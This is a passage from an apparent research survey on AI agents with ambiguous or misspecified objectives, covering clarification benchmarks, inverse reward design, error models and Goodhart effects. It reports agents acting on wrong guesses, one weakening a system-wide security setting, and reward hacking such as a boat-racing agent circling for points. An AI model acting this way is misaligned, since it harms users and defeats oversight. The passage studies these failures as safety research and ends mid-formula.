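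In one problem, the instruction to "sort" a list became an instruction to "organize" it "based on the 'id'". GPT5-Coder asked whether this meant sorting and, if so, in which direction. Qwen2.5-Coder first asked about the structure of the items and needed three turns to get to the sorting order. CodeLlama sorted the list in ascending order without asking anything.

Over a whole conversation, GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing details and Claude Opus 4.1 recovered 93%. CodeX and Aider, which are also built on GPT-5, recovered 75% and 40%. The software around a model may therefore affect the questions it asks as much as the model does.

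GPT5-Coder took 1.5 turns on average for the details it recovered, and Qwen2.5-Coder took 2.4. GPT5-Coder tended to put several questions in one message, while Qwen2.5-Coder often identified another missing detail only after receiving an answer. These averages leave out details the agents never asked about, so a low average can be misleading. CodeLlama, for example, averaged only 1.6 turns but recovered just 39% of the details.

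Li and colleagues also measured how many of the important questions an agent asked, first in its opening reply and then over a whole conversation. Every agent scored lower over the whole conversation, and GPT5-Coder fell from 0.87 to 0.53. This drop is hard to interpret because further turns can't remove a question the agent has already asked. The two settings probably scored questions differently.

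The simulated user was also easier to deal with than a real one. It looked for keywords in each question and returned the correct answer from a script, or told the agent to follow standard practice if it found none. This matching was fairly reliable. GPT-4o rechecked 200 turns and judged that the simulated user had missed five valid questions and wrongly accepted two others. But because the simulated user never agreed out of habit, the test can't show what happens when users confirm a wrong reading.

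Good answers can improve performance a lot. GPT-4o solved 89% of the problems when it had all the details and 9% when it had only the defective versions. That gap is much larger than the effect of ambiguity in AgentNoiseBench, because the missing details were often impossible to guess. In one defective version, the task was only to write a function to "process" a list of integers, while the original task was to sum the even ones.

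### Misleading explanations and harmful guesses

Asking the user helps less when the instruction contains a false statement that the user believes. For example, a user may report a software fault accurately but blame the wrong file. The agent then has to discover the user's mistake by looking at the code.

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes misleading, ambiguous or incomplete instructions whose flaws become evident only once the agent starts work. Some come from SWE-Bench, a test based on real software problems. To make failures repeatable, the researchers froze each task just before the critical decision and asked the model only for its next action. Another language model then judged whether that action was faithful to the instructions, to the agent's earlier steps and to what it could see. Even the strongest models sometimes acted on invented or misread information.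 Freezing the task makes it easier to compare models, but it can't show whether an agent would have noticed its error one step later.

An agent can also do harm when the instruction is harmless and accurate but slightly ambiguous. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer much as a person does, and found that such ambiguities could lead the agents to take unsafe actions nobody wanted. In one case the user wanted a restricted account, and the agent weakened a security setting for the whole system.

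Jones and colleagues counted only cases where the agent misunderstood the user and then deliberately worked towards a harmful result. They left out errors of execution, such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Save". Because they used an automated search to find requests that cause this behaviour, their success rates don't show how often it happens in everyday use. They argue that users can't be expected to prevent it with better instructions, because listing every unwanted side effect would defeat the purpose of using ordinary language.

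### Comparison with people

AgentAbstain and ClarEval report no scores for people on the same tasks, so it is hard to say how poor a score of 59% is. People also act on guesses, sometimes without noticing. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people who know that the ark was Noah's still answer "two", because they correct the question in their heads.

People also guess on purpose. If a manager says "send the report to Anna" and the company has two Annas, an assistant will probably choose the one who works on the project, because asking would annoy the manager and sending an ordinary report to the wrong colleague does little harm. If the report contained everyone's salaries, the same assistant would be more likely to check. The agents in AgentAbstain made little distinction between guesses that risk little harm and guesses that risk a lot.

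Some guesses that count against an agent would seem sensible in a person. One AgentAbstain task used the verb "finalize", which could mean saving a document or sending it. Opus 4.7 saved it. Liu and colleagues call such outcomes "safety-by-luck" because the model never mentioned the ambiguity. But saving is also the better choice when the instruction is unclear, since the user can still send the document later.

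An experienced assistant can guess well partly because they know their manager and remember last week's requests. An agent in a test usually has only the prompt and a few simulated files. It is fairer to compare the agent to a temporary worker on their first morning, who would probably ask more questions than an experienced assistant does.

### Newer models and accidental input

The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Companies have since released several stronger models, which may do better, but progress on ordinary tasks doesn't guarantee it. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the share of sound tasks handled correctly in AgentAbstain rose from 74% to 87%, while the share of defective tasks handled correctly fell from 70% to 61%. GPT-5.5 was better at telling the two apart, with a d′ of 1.78 against 1.39, but it was also more inclined to act. The later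 Claude and Gemini models, in contrast, appear to hold back more reliably than the earlier ones. However, the earlier models compared, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, are the small, cheap versions in their families, so the difference may be due more to size than to release date.

A larger gap in the evidence is that none of these studies tests what an agent does with words that nobody addressed to it, such as a remark that a microphone picked up or a message pasted into the wrong window. In all of them, the instruction comes from a user who wants something done. The experiments with gibberish come closer, but they mostly measured how much text a model wrote, not what an agent did with its tools.

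AgentAbstain's paired design would suit such a test. In one version, the user could tell the agent to delete the old report. In the other, the user could ask the agent to summarise a conversation in which one colleague says the same words to another. An agent would fail if it deleted the report in both versions or in neither. To estimate how often an agent would act by accident in a real office, the testers would also need to know how many overheard sentences it receives for each real instruction.

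## Treating a stated objective as evidence

An instruction can be wrong and still reveal a lot about what the person wants. A system can treat the instruction as evidence about the intended objective and weigh it against whatever else it knows, as an alternative to obeying, correcting or rejecting it.

### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea for reward functions. In its example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a pot of gold quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function with only those terrains in mind. It gives the robot no reason to avoid lava, so the robot drives straight into lava when it later encounters some.

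Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Alice probably wrote a reward function that works well where she expected to use it. In symbols,

P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β · w*ᵀφ̃)

Each reward function is a list of weights, one for each feature of the terrain. w̃ is the list Alice wrote, and w* is the list that would express what she wants. M is the environment she had in mind, which contains no lava. φ̃ lists how much of each feature the robot meets on average when it follows w̃ in M, such as six squares of dirt and one of grass. Multiplying each amount by its weight in w* and adding the results gives w*ᵀφ̃, which measures how good the robot's behaviour is by Alice's real standards. β describes her skill as a designer. If β is zero, she is equally likely to write any reward function, and if it is large, she nearly always writes one of the best. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

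Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability that some candidate weights w are the intended ones:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · wᵀφ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior, the probability the robot gave to w before it received Alice's reward function. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β · wᵀφ̃) over all the reward functions she could have written, each with its own φ̃. Dividing by Z(w) stops a candidate from being rated likely merely because it gives every behaviour a high score. An exact calculation would require planning the robot's behaviour for every possible reward function, so the researchers used approximations. In one of them, the robot calculates as if it had watched β demonstrations of the behaviour that Alice's reward function produces.

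No route in M crosses lava, so the weight on lava affects neither wᵀφ̃ nor Z(w). The robot's belief about lava therefore stays at the prior, and the robot does not treat the missing penalty as evidence that lava is harmless.

Listeners, like the robot, interpret ordinary speech by considering what the other person could have said instead. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

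### Planning for the worst case

The robot can be uncertain about lava and still drive into it. Suppose the direct route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, a detour takes eight steps, and each step subtracts one point from the score. If the robot gives equal probability to lava weights of −10, 0 and +10, the average weight is zero. The direct route then has an average score of −4 and the detour −8, so a robot that maximises the average score drives into the lava.

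Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead drew a sample of plausible weights and had the robot choose the route with the highest worst-case score. In the example, the direct route could score as low as −14, so the robot takes the detour. They took the worst case separately at each step, which proved more robust than taking it for the whole route. This is probably because a small sample may not include a single set of weights that assigns a low value to every terrain.

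The robot also needs a baseline for comparing its options, because adding a constant to the features of every option can change which one has the best worst case, even though it should not change the decision. If the baseline is the robot's starting position, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure. Typical behaviour in the training environment worked best as a baseline in a preliminary test.

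This caution makes the robot avoid anything new, even things Alice would have liked, such as a second, much larger pot of gold.

### What the experiments tested

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on simulated robots in grid maps and measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simpler versions, where robots could identify each terrain directly, those that used inverse reward design and worst-case planning entered lava substantially less often than those that took the reward function literally. The method also helped when two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about lava, which looked like the target to one and like grass to the other.

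In harder versions, the robot received only 50 numbers describing each square, and none of them stood for lava. When the reward function was a simple formula of those numbers, the results were about as good as before. When it relied on a classifier trained to recognize only dirt, grass and target, every method did worse, because the classifier could classify lava as the target.

These are good results for errors of omission, but weaker evidence that a stated reward function is a careful choice. In the simpler versions, the researchers picked the stated reward function at random, and the robots could still avoid lava because they only needed to know that the training maps had none. A robot that never moved would also have scored perfectly on this measure.

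### When nobody designed the input

If an engineer tests a robot before releasing it, it is reasonable to assume that its objective was carefully designed. The assumption is weaker when a person gives a thermostat a single spoken command, and it is false when the thermostat picks up a voice from the television.

An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a heating controller accepts any setting from 00 to 99 and can bring the bedroom to that temperature. It considers two objectives equally likely, a room at 16 degrees and a room at 20, and each degree of error costs one point. With β at 1, the formula for Alice becomes

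D(u | w) = exp(−|u − w|) / 2.164

where u is the setting the controller receives, w is the temperature the person wants, and dividing by 2.164 makes the probabilities of all the settings add up to one.

Now suppose a child presses 9 and 4. A room at 94 degrees is 78 points short of perfect for someone who wants 16, and 74 points short for someone who wants 20. Neither preference plausibly explains a request for 94, but the request is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely under the second. The probability the controller assigns to the person wanting 20 degrees therefore rises from 50% to 98.2%.

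Any setting of 20 or more has the same effect. The formula only compares wishes with each other, so an input that fits every wish very poorly is still strong evidence for the one it fits best.

Lowering β, so that the controller assumes designers are less reliable, is a poor remedy for accidental settings because it also weakens the response to sensible ones. With β at 0.1, the child's setting of 94 raises the belief in 20 degrees only to 59%, but a sensible setting of 17 raises the belief in 16 degrees only to 56%, compared with 88% when β is 1.

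### Allowing for accidents

A better repair is to give the controller one more explanation, that the input has nothing to do with any wish. Let ε be the probability of an accident before the controller sees the input, and let N(u) be the probability that an accident would produce u. The likelihood is then

P(u | w) = (1 − ε) · D(u | w) + ε · N(u)

The second term does not contain w, because an accident is equally likely whatever the person wants. Applying Bayes' rule gives

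P(w | u) = a · P_D(w | u) + (1 − a) · P(w)

where P_D(w | u) is the belief the controller would have if it ruled out accidents, and a is the probability that somebody meant the input:

a = (1 − ε) · D(u) / ((1 − ε) · D(u) + ε · N(u))

D(u) is the average of D(u | w) over the candidate objectives, weighted by the prior. The formula for a is the same as the one for the share of a smart speaker's activations that are intended, with D(u) and N(u) in place of the two acceptance rates. If no candidate objective would produce u, then D(u) and a are both zero, and the controller's belief equals the prior.

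In the example, suppose that 1% of inputs are accidents and an accident is equally likely to produce any of the 100 settings. The results for four settings follow.

| Setting received | Belief in 20 degrees, accidents ruled out | Belief in 20 degrees, accidents allowed | Probability of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 11.9% | 12.0% | 0.1% |
| 26 | 98.2% | 91.1% | 15% |
| 30 | 98.2% | 54.6% | 90% |
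| 94 | 98.2% | 50.0% | nearly 100% |

The repair removes almost all the influence of the absurd setting and hardly affects the sensible one. It works only if ε is above zero. Prompting Claude Code to treat a dog's keystrokes as secret commands amounted to setting ε to zero.

Once its belief is back at the prior, the controller should act as if it had received no instruction. Worst-case planning can produce this behaviour if the controller compares each option with doing nothing. Suppose the bedroom is at 19 degrees. Cooling it would be worse for someone who wants 20, and warming it would be worse for someone who wants 16, so doing nothing has the best worst case. Without that comparison, a child touching the keypad would cause the controller to move the room to 18 degrees, halfway between the two candidates.

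A controller that acts as if uninstructed may still heat the room. If the room were at 12 degrees, both candidates would favour heating, and the same rule would heat it to 16. A designer who wants the controller to do nothing without a real instruction must add a separate rule for that.

### Robots that discount irrelevant input

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, built a similar repair for a robot arm that learns from people pushing it. A person might push the arm away because it is too close to their body, while the robot's model of what people want includes only the arm's distance from the table. If the push also lowers the arm, the robot may wrongly learn to stay near the table.

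Their robot therefore estimates whether a push is relevant to anything it knows about. It compares the person's effort with the least effort that would have caused the same change:

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the actual push, u* is the gentlest push with the same effect on the features in the robot's model, ‖ ‖² measures effort, and k is the number of separate forces in a push. Someone who wants the arm closer to the table will push it straight down, which gives a high β̂. A mostly sideways push lowers the arm inefficiently, so it gives a low β̂. The robot uses β̂ to calculate the probability that the push was relevant, and it learns less as that probability falls. If the probability is zero, the robot keeps its prior.

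In a study with 12 participants, this method produced significantly less error than ordinary learning when people corrected something the robot's model didn't include. When the model did include it, there was no significant difference, though 12 participants might be too few to detect a modest one.

An irrelevant push may be an accident, or the person may have wanted something missing from the robot's list of objectives. The robot should ignore an accident but ask about an unfamiliar wish. A low value of *a* could mean either. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, a 2020 follow-up, adds that the robot can mistake a missing objective for slight noise if one of its known objectives fits the push fairly well.

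Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made a simpler allowance for accidents in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, an early demonstration of training from human feedback. They showed people pairs of short video clips and trained a reward function to predict which clip they would choose. In the standard model, the chance of choosing the worse clip shrinks towards zero as the gap in reward grows. At a gap of 10 points, it is about one in 22,000, so a single stray click could distort the reward function considerably. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps the chance of a wrong choice at or above 5% however large the gap is.

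### One number, three error models

The accident term covers noise unrelated to what the person wants, but slips are related to it. Suppose the heating controller receives 61. If it rules out accidents, it assigns a 98% probability to the person wanting 20 degrees. With the 1% allowance for accidents, that probability returns to 50%. But 61 is also 16 with its digits swapped. If the controller keeps the 1% allowance and adds a one-in-a-thousand chance that the person swaps the digits, it assigns an 84% probability to the person wanting 16.

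The controller receives the same number each time, but it infers one objective or the other depending on what its designers assumed about errors. The designers cannot tell from the number alone which assumption is right. They need data on the errors that the people and devices involved actually make.

The same data should set N(u). If a speech recogniser often outputs "okay" when nobody said it, N(u) should be much higher for "okay" than for a detailed request. Designers who assume uniform noise will trust the words that the recogniser most often outputs by mistake.

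### Using later behaviour

A system that sees more than one input can use a person's later actions to work out what went wrong. Suppose a person who wants the bedroom at 20 degrees sets the thermostat to 26. The dial may be loose and have jumped past 20, which is noise. The person may have turned it to the wrong number, which is an error they are likely to correct when they notice it. Or they may believe that a higher setting heats the room faster, which is a bias, because they are correctly carrying out a mistaken plan. In that case, they will probably set the thermostat to 26 every cold evening and turn it down when the room reaches 20.

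A system that recorded only the thermostat settings would infer that this household likes 26 degrees, but if it also recorded when people turned the dial down, it could separate their goal from their mistaken belief about how boilers work.

Some habits are harder to classify because the person would disown them. Suppose someone turns up the heating whenever they hear rain, even if the room is warm. The system could offer to tell them the weather forecast when they plan the week's settings. Someone who wants a warmer room on rainy days has a use for the forecast, while someone with an unconscious habit probably won't care. The system could also ask directly, though people may describe their own habits wrongly.

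These tests all favour explanations in which people have fairly stable goals and pursue them fairly competently. Without an assumption like this, other explanations fit the behaviour just as well.

### Why simplicity is not enough

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that behaviour alone reveals little about a person's preferences. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function representing what the person wants and p is a planner that turns those wants into actions, including any irrationality. The pair fits if p(R) equals the person's policy, which is what they would do in every situation.

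For any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the pair fit. For example, suppose somebody sets the heating to 16 every night. At least four pairs predict this:

- The person wants 16 degrees and chooses well.
- The person wants to be as far from 16 degrees as possible and always chooses the worst option.
- The person wants nothing, and the planner simply produces this behaviour.
- The person wants only to press 1 and then 6, and does so.

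Watching the person for longer cannot separate them, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy.

Scientists often deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any pair that fits can generate the policy, so it cannot be much simpler than the policy. The pair in which the person wants nothing consists of the policy and a reward of zero, so it is hardly longer than that minimum. The pair with a reward for pressing the keys is nearly as short. The pair in which the person always chooses the worst option is as simple as the sensible one, apart from two minus signs, so choosing the simplest pair does not even distinguish a reward function from its opposite.

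The realistic explanation is probably longer than the empty ones because it has to include the details of human bias, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but do not prove it. The results they do prove assume a "reasonable" programming language, since in a contrived one any chosen pair could have the shortest program.

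Examining how an agent reached a decision can sometimes help reveal its objective. For example, a poker player with a strong hand might stay in against a confident opponent for either of two reasons. The player may want to win money and have calculated from the cards that the opponent's hand is probably weaker. Or the player may want to flatter the opponent by losing, and have judged from the opponent's confidence that their hand is stronger. The reasoning differs between the two cases, but an observer would still need to know what each step means to tell them apart, which is hard in a program and much harder in a brain.

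People nevertheless judge one another's wishes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Two examples are that Alice designed her reward function sensibly and that people usually mean what they say. A system that learns from human writing can read many statements about what people want, but it still has to assume that most of them are sincere.

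In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) get the missing information from examples. They collect behaviour from tasks whose reward functions they already know, and train a model to predict the reward from the behaviour. With enough data, the predictions become as good as the behaviour allows, even when that behaviour is clumsy or consists of gestures. This guarantee holds only if people behave the same way in training and in use. A controller trained on attentive volunteers would have no examples of children pressing keys, so its designers would have to collect examples of accidental input too.

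### How much a wrong error model matters

No model of human error will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small fault in the model causes a small fault in the inferred objective. Skalse and Abate (2024) showed in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that it can cause a very large one. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, and measured error on a scale where 0 means that the inferred and true reward functions rank all policies the same way. If the system is wrong, however slightly, about how much a person discounts future rewards or how actions change the environment, the error can be about 0.5, at which point the two reward functions are nearly unrelated.

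In their analysis, by contrast, a wrong value of β does no harm if the system knows a person's whole policy, because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. With a single instruction, as in the heating example, β still determines how much the instruction changes the controller's belief.

These are worst cases, and ordinary cases look better. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) also proves that tiny faults in a model of human behavior can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but it identifies conditions under which the error grows only in proportion to the fault. In its experiments, better models of people consistently led to better inferred rewards. This makes work on error models worthwhile, although it gives no guarantee for any particular system.

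A system can also be wrong about which options a person had. Suppose a thermostat dial sticks at 20, so someone who wants 22 leaves it there. A controller that models the dial as going up to 30 will infer that they want 20. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, a robot that overestimates what people can do learns the wrong reward, while one that underestimates it learns nothing and stays at its prior. Underestimating is therefore safer when a wrong objective could do serious damage.

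Human feedback for language models raises the same problem. The usual method fits one fixed β for all raters and treats every deviation as random noise. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β because some deviations come from systematic bias. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that uneven attention can produce comparisons that no reward function fits. Suppose a rater's choices imply that answer A is one point better than B, and B is one point better than C. A should then be two points better than C. If the rater skims A and C and chooses between them almost at random, the implied gap is close to zero, and no set of scores matches all three comparisons.

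People may also still be learning what to do. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies an observer who must infer what someone wants when that person acts badly at first and improves. The paper proves guarantees for some versions of the problem and shows that none are possible for others.

### Language models as readers of intent

Inverse reward design needs a list of candidate objectives and a formula for how people express them. Nobody can write these out by hand for ordinary conversation, but language models can supply part of them. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) describes a system called CLIPS, which considers several plans a person might have and uses a language model, in place of D(u | w), to estimate how likely the person's instruction would be under each plan.

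A system's estimate of what a person wants should depend on who is speaking. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) separates what a particular person tends to mean from how they tend to phrase it, including the mistakes they make. A system with such a model could learn that one member of a household often says "lights" when they mean "heating" and that another never does.

Current models do not adapt to speakers that well. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), models followed building instructions that left out details. When the speaker expected listeners to fill the gaps from context, the models did so in 89% to 98% of cases. When the speaker meant the words literally, the models still tended to fill the gaps from context, despite repeated errors, and began to add erratic actions. Inferring wishes from behaviour is harder still. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) reports that Gemini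 3.1 Pro correctly named about 63% of people's preferences between options and 52% of their preferences about the order of steps.

Other researchers keep the stated objective but train systems to rely on it less. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains against a set of plausible reward functions, much as Alice's robot plans for the worst of several candidates. This can protect against a wrong weight, but only if the set contains a reward function close to the intended objective.

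Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the robot's uncertainty to be most useful for deciding what to ask the designer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does something similar. It trains a system on the stated reward function, shows people the resulting behaviour beside that of a reference system, and asks which they prefer. It then changes the reward function only where that function had wrongly given a high score. If somebody had typed 61 instead of 16 for a bedroom's temperature, seeing the room at 61 degrees, preferably in a simulation, would expose the error.

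## How optimisation enlarges errors in an objective

When a system scores many options once each and picks the one with the highest score, random errors in the objective don't average out as they would if it scored one option many times. An option can win because it is good or because it is overrated.

### Why the winner is overrated

Suppose a system has to choose among heating schedules that are all equally good. It scores each one by adding random noise to its true value, and the noise follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The noise lowers scores as often as it raises them. But since the schedules are equally good, the one with the highest score is simply the one with the luckiest noise. The more schedules the system compares, the luckier the winner:

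| Options compared | Average overrating of the winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

The choice does no harm here, although the owner will be disappointed. If the schedules really differ, and their true values also follow a bell curve, the share of the winner's lead over the average that is real is

v² / (v² + n²)

where v is the standard deviation of the true values and n that of the noise. If the two are equal, half the lead is real. The best of 1,000 schedules then scores about 4.6 above average and is really 2.3 better, so searching is still worthwhile. If the noise is three times as large as the real differences, only a tenth of the lead is real. The winner scores about 10 above average and is 1 better.

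Scoring the winning candidate again with fresh noise would show that it was overrated, because luck in one measurement doesn't carry over to the next. Rescoring doesn't help if the error is in the objective itself. If a temperature controller's target is mistakenly set to 61 degrees instead of 16, an overheated bedroom will get the same excellent score every time.

### A reward signal that is wrong in the same places

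*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies errors that recur. In its model, an agent moves between states, each with a true reward and an observed reward between 0 and 1. The two agree in most states. One example is a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. Another is a real agent trained on a boat-racing game, which circled a lagoon hitting the same targets repeatedly. It lost every race but scored about 20% more than a winning strategy would have.

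They first proved that no agent can cope with every possible corruption. They measured performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than one that knew the true rewards from the start. Any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image, in which a state with true reward r has true reward 1 − r instead, and the corruption differs so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. Similarly, the robot can't rule out that its owner wants it to shower and that the reward for baking cakes is the faulty one.

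Everitt and colleagues then made the problem easier by limiting the number of corrupt states, letting the agent reach any state and stay there, and assuming that good states were plentiful. An agent that maximised observed reward could still do almost as badly as possible, and so could one that treated observed reward only as evidence of the true reward, as inverse reward design does. After exploring, the second agent settles on the state whose observed reward best suggests a high true reward, but the assumptions allow that state to be corrupt. This is a worst-case result, and an agent that knew which sensors tend to fail could do much better on average.

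The agent can also do better if it can learn about one state while it is in another. For example, the robot could ask somebody in the kitchen whether it should be standing in the shower. If at most k states are corrupt and the agent can check a reward from more than 2k states, most of the answers must be right. This works for a faulty sensor that gives wrong readings only in certain places, but not for a mistyped objective, which stays the same in every room.

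### A missing term

An objective can also be accurate about everything it includes but omit something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which people value several attributes, limited resources force trade-offs among them, and the objective includes only some of them. If the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the system could still raise its score by reducing that attribute and using the freed resources to increase an included one.

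One example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100, so the best possible result is 5 for each, or 20 in total.

Suppose the service starts at 4 each for revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being, a total of 16, and its objective includes only revenue and engagement. The system can first use the spare resources to raise those two to about 5.8 each, bringing the total to 19.7. After that, it can improve its score only by reducing diversity and well-being. If those can't fall below zero, revenue and engagement end at about 7.1 each and the total at 14.1, which is less than at the start. Anyone who evaluated the service during the first stage would have concluded that the objective worked.

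The loss is limited in this example because the neglected attributes cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also worked out when the loss has no limit. The condition is that no attribute can go to an extreme, in either direction, while the true value stays above a fixed level. If this condition holds and a neglected attribute can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes the true value below any given level. If this condition doesn't hold, some incomplete objectives are harmless, for example because people would accept an endless loss of diversity in exchange for enough revenue.

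They also show that a person who revises the objective at regular intervals can end up better off, even if the system behaves as unhelpfully as the current objective allows. For the recommender, that would mean adding diversity to the objective when diversity starts to fall, so somebody would have to be measuring it.

### Light and heavy tails

Noise that follows a bell curve is fairly benign because very large errors are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when such errors are still rare, but less so. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

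A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Typing errors in numbers could easily produce one. If one entry in 100 gains an extra zero, one in 10,000 gains two, and so on, the chance that a number is at least x times too large is roughly 1/x², which is a heavy tail.

Kwa and colleagues studied language models trained on human feedback. Developers usually penalise such a model for straying from its original behaviour, so training maximises

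average of U − β · KL

where U is the score from a reward model learned from people's judgements, β sets the strength of the penalty, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved. It is the average of log(P/Q) over the model's outputs, where P is the new probability of an output and Q the original one. The learned reward is the sum of the true value V and an error X. The penalty should keep the model among outputs for which the reward model is reliable.

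With heavy-tailed errors, the KL penalty can fail completely. If the model produces outputs whose error is above a large number t with probability only 1/t, the average reward rises by about t × 1/t = 1. The following table shows the KL divergence this requires under two assumptions about how often such errors occurred before optimisation.

| t | Errors above t had probability 1/t³ | Errors followed a standard normal curve |
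|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 500,000 |

With the heavy tail, the same gain requires almost no change in the model's behaviour as t grows. A model could therefore reach any average reward, however high, while behaving almost exactly as it did before training. It would occasionally produce something with an enormous false score, and its true value would hardly change. With the normal curve, the required change in behaviour grows so steeply that this strategy is useless.

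If the errors have light tails and are independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. This is because, when the true value and the error both have light tails, an extremely high total of the two usually requires both to be high. If the error has heavy tails, an extremely high total is more likely to come from a single extreme error.

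These theorems show that worthless models with high rewards exist, but Kwa and colleagues don't expect training always to find them. They checked two current reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. The scores mostly looked normal, although the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. A policy that produced their best string 1% of the time would have used 13.35 units of KL and raised the average reward by about 0.03. A stronger search might have found text that the model overrates more.

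Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety, because in practice errors probably depend on true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of true value, but only middling options have any error. The highest scores then all go to middling options, and harder optimisation brings the true value back to average. They suspect that a dependence of this kind explains why Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that language models got worse when trained too hard on a learned reward.

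Capping the reward removes the heavy tail, but it can introduce a new error if the large values are accurate. For example, if a trading program's reward stops rising at a certain profit and stops falling at a certain loss, it penalises ruin no more than that loss.

### How accurate an objective must be

Two papers from 2026 examine how good an objective must be for a powerful system to optimise it safely. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an objective as catastrophic if optimising it without limit drives the true value to its lowest possible level. It then examines which tests of accuracy would rule out every catastrophic objective.

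The first model has a finite number of options. For example, two trains approach a junction with two switches, which gives four settings. The true values are 0.9 if both trains go straight on, 0.7 and 0.4 if one of them turns, and 0 if both turn and crash. An objective that is right about the first three settings but gives the crash a score of 1 is catastrophic. In general, if people consider no option perfect, a single wrong score is enough to make an objective catastrophic, however many options there are. If they consider some options perfect, a catastrophic objective usually has to be wrong about all of those and one more.

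When the world varies continuously, an objective can match the true one arbitrarily closely over any share of possible states below 100% and still be catastrophic to optimise. Cross and colleagues construct such an objective by adding a spike so thin, at the worst state, that a test on sampled states would almost certainly miss it.

In their third model, the objective includes the attributes omitted earlier and errs only in how it trades attributes off. Suppose a restaurant's agent has an objective that includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, as the owner's does. If the objective puts too much weight on the number of meals, the agent may serve as many as the budget allows and neglect satisfaction entirely. Every outcome in which no attribute can improve without a loss in another results from some objective of this kind, including whichever of those outcomes the owner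 likes least.

Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that catastrophic objectives exist, and that the objective with the spike is not very natural. The likelihood of a bad result depends on how errors arise and how many options there are. Suppose each setting at the junction has a 1% chance of receiving a random score between 0 and 1 instead of its true one. The chance that a wrong score beats the best true score of 0.9 is then about 0.4%. A railway with 20 switches has about a million settings. If its best true score is also 0.9, about 1,000 settings will have wrong scores above that, and the system will almost certainly choose one of them, because the search is larger even though the objective is just as accurate. The chosen setting is then effectively random, which could be dangerous on a busy railway.

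#### Counting bits

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures an objective's accuracy by how much information it contains about what its designers want. The paper considers objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them, and that the designers fix before the agent learns about its environment. It counts a result as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between two baselines. The upper baseline is the value of acting without any information. For example, an untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but fairly harmless. The lower baseline is the value of competently pursuing an arbitrary goal, which could mean rearranging the world into something unrecognisable.

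In the simplest version of their model, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, independently of the others. If s is the share of outcomes that are safe, a the share that the agent can bring about in its actual environment, and V the required probability of a safe result, the objective needs at least

(1/a) · [V · log₂(V/s) + (1 − V) · log₂((1 − V)/(1 − s))]

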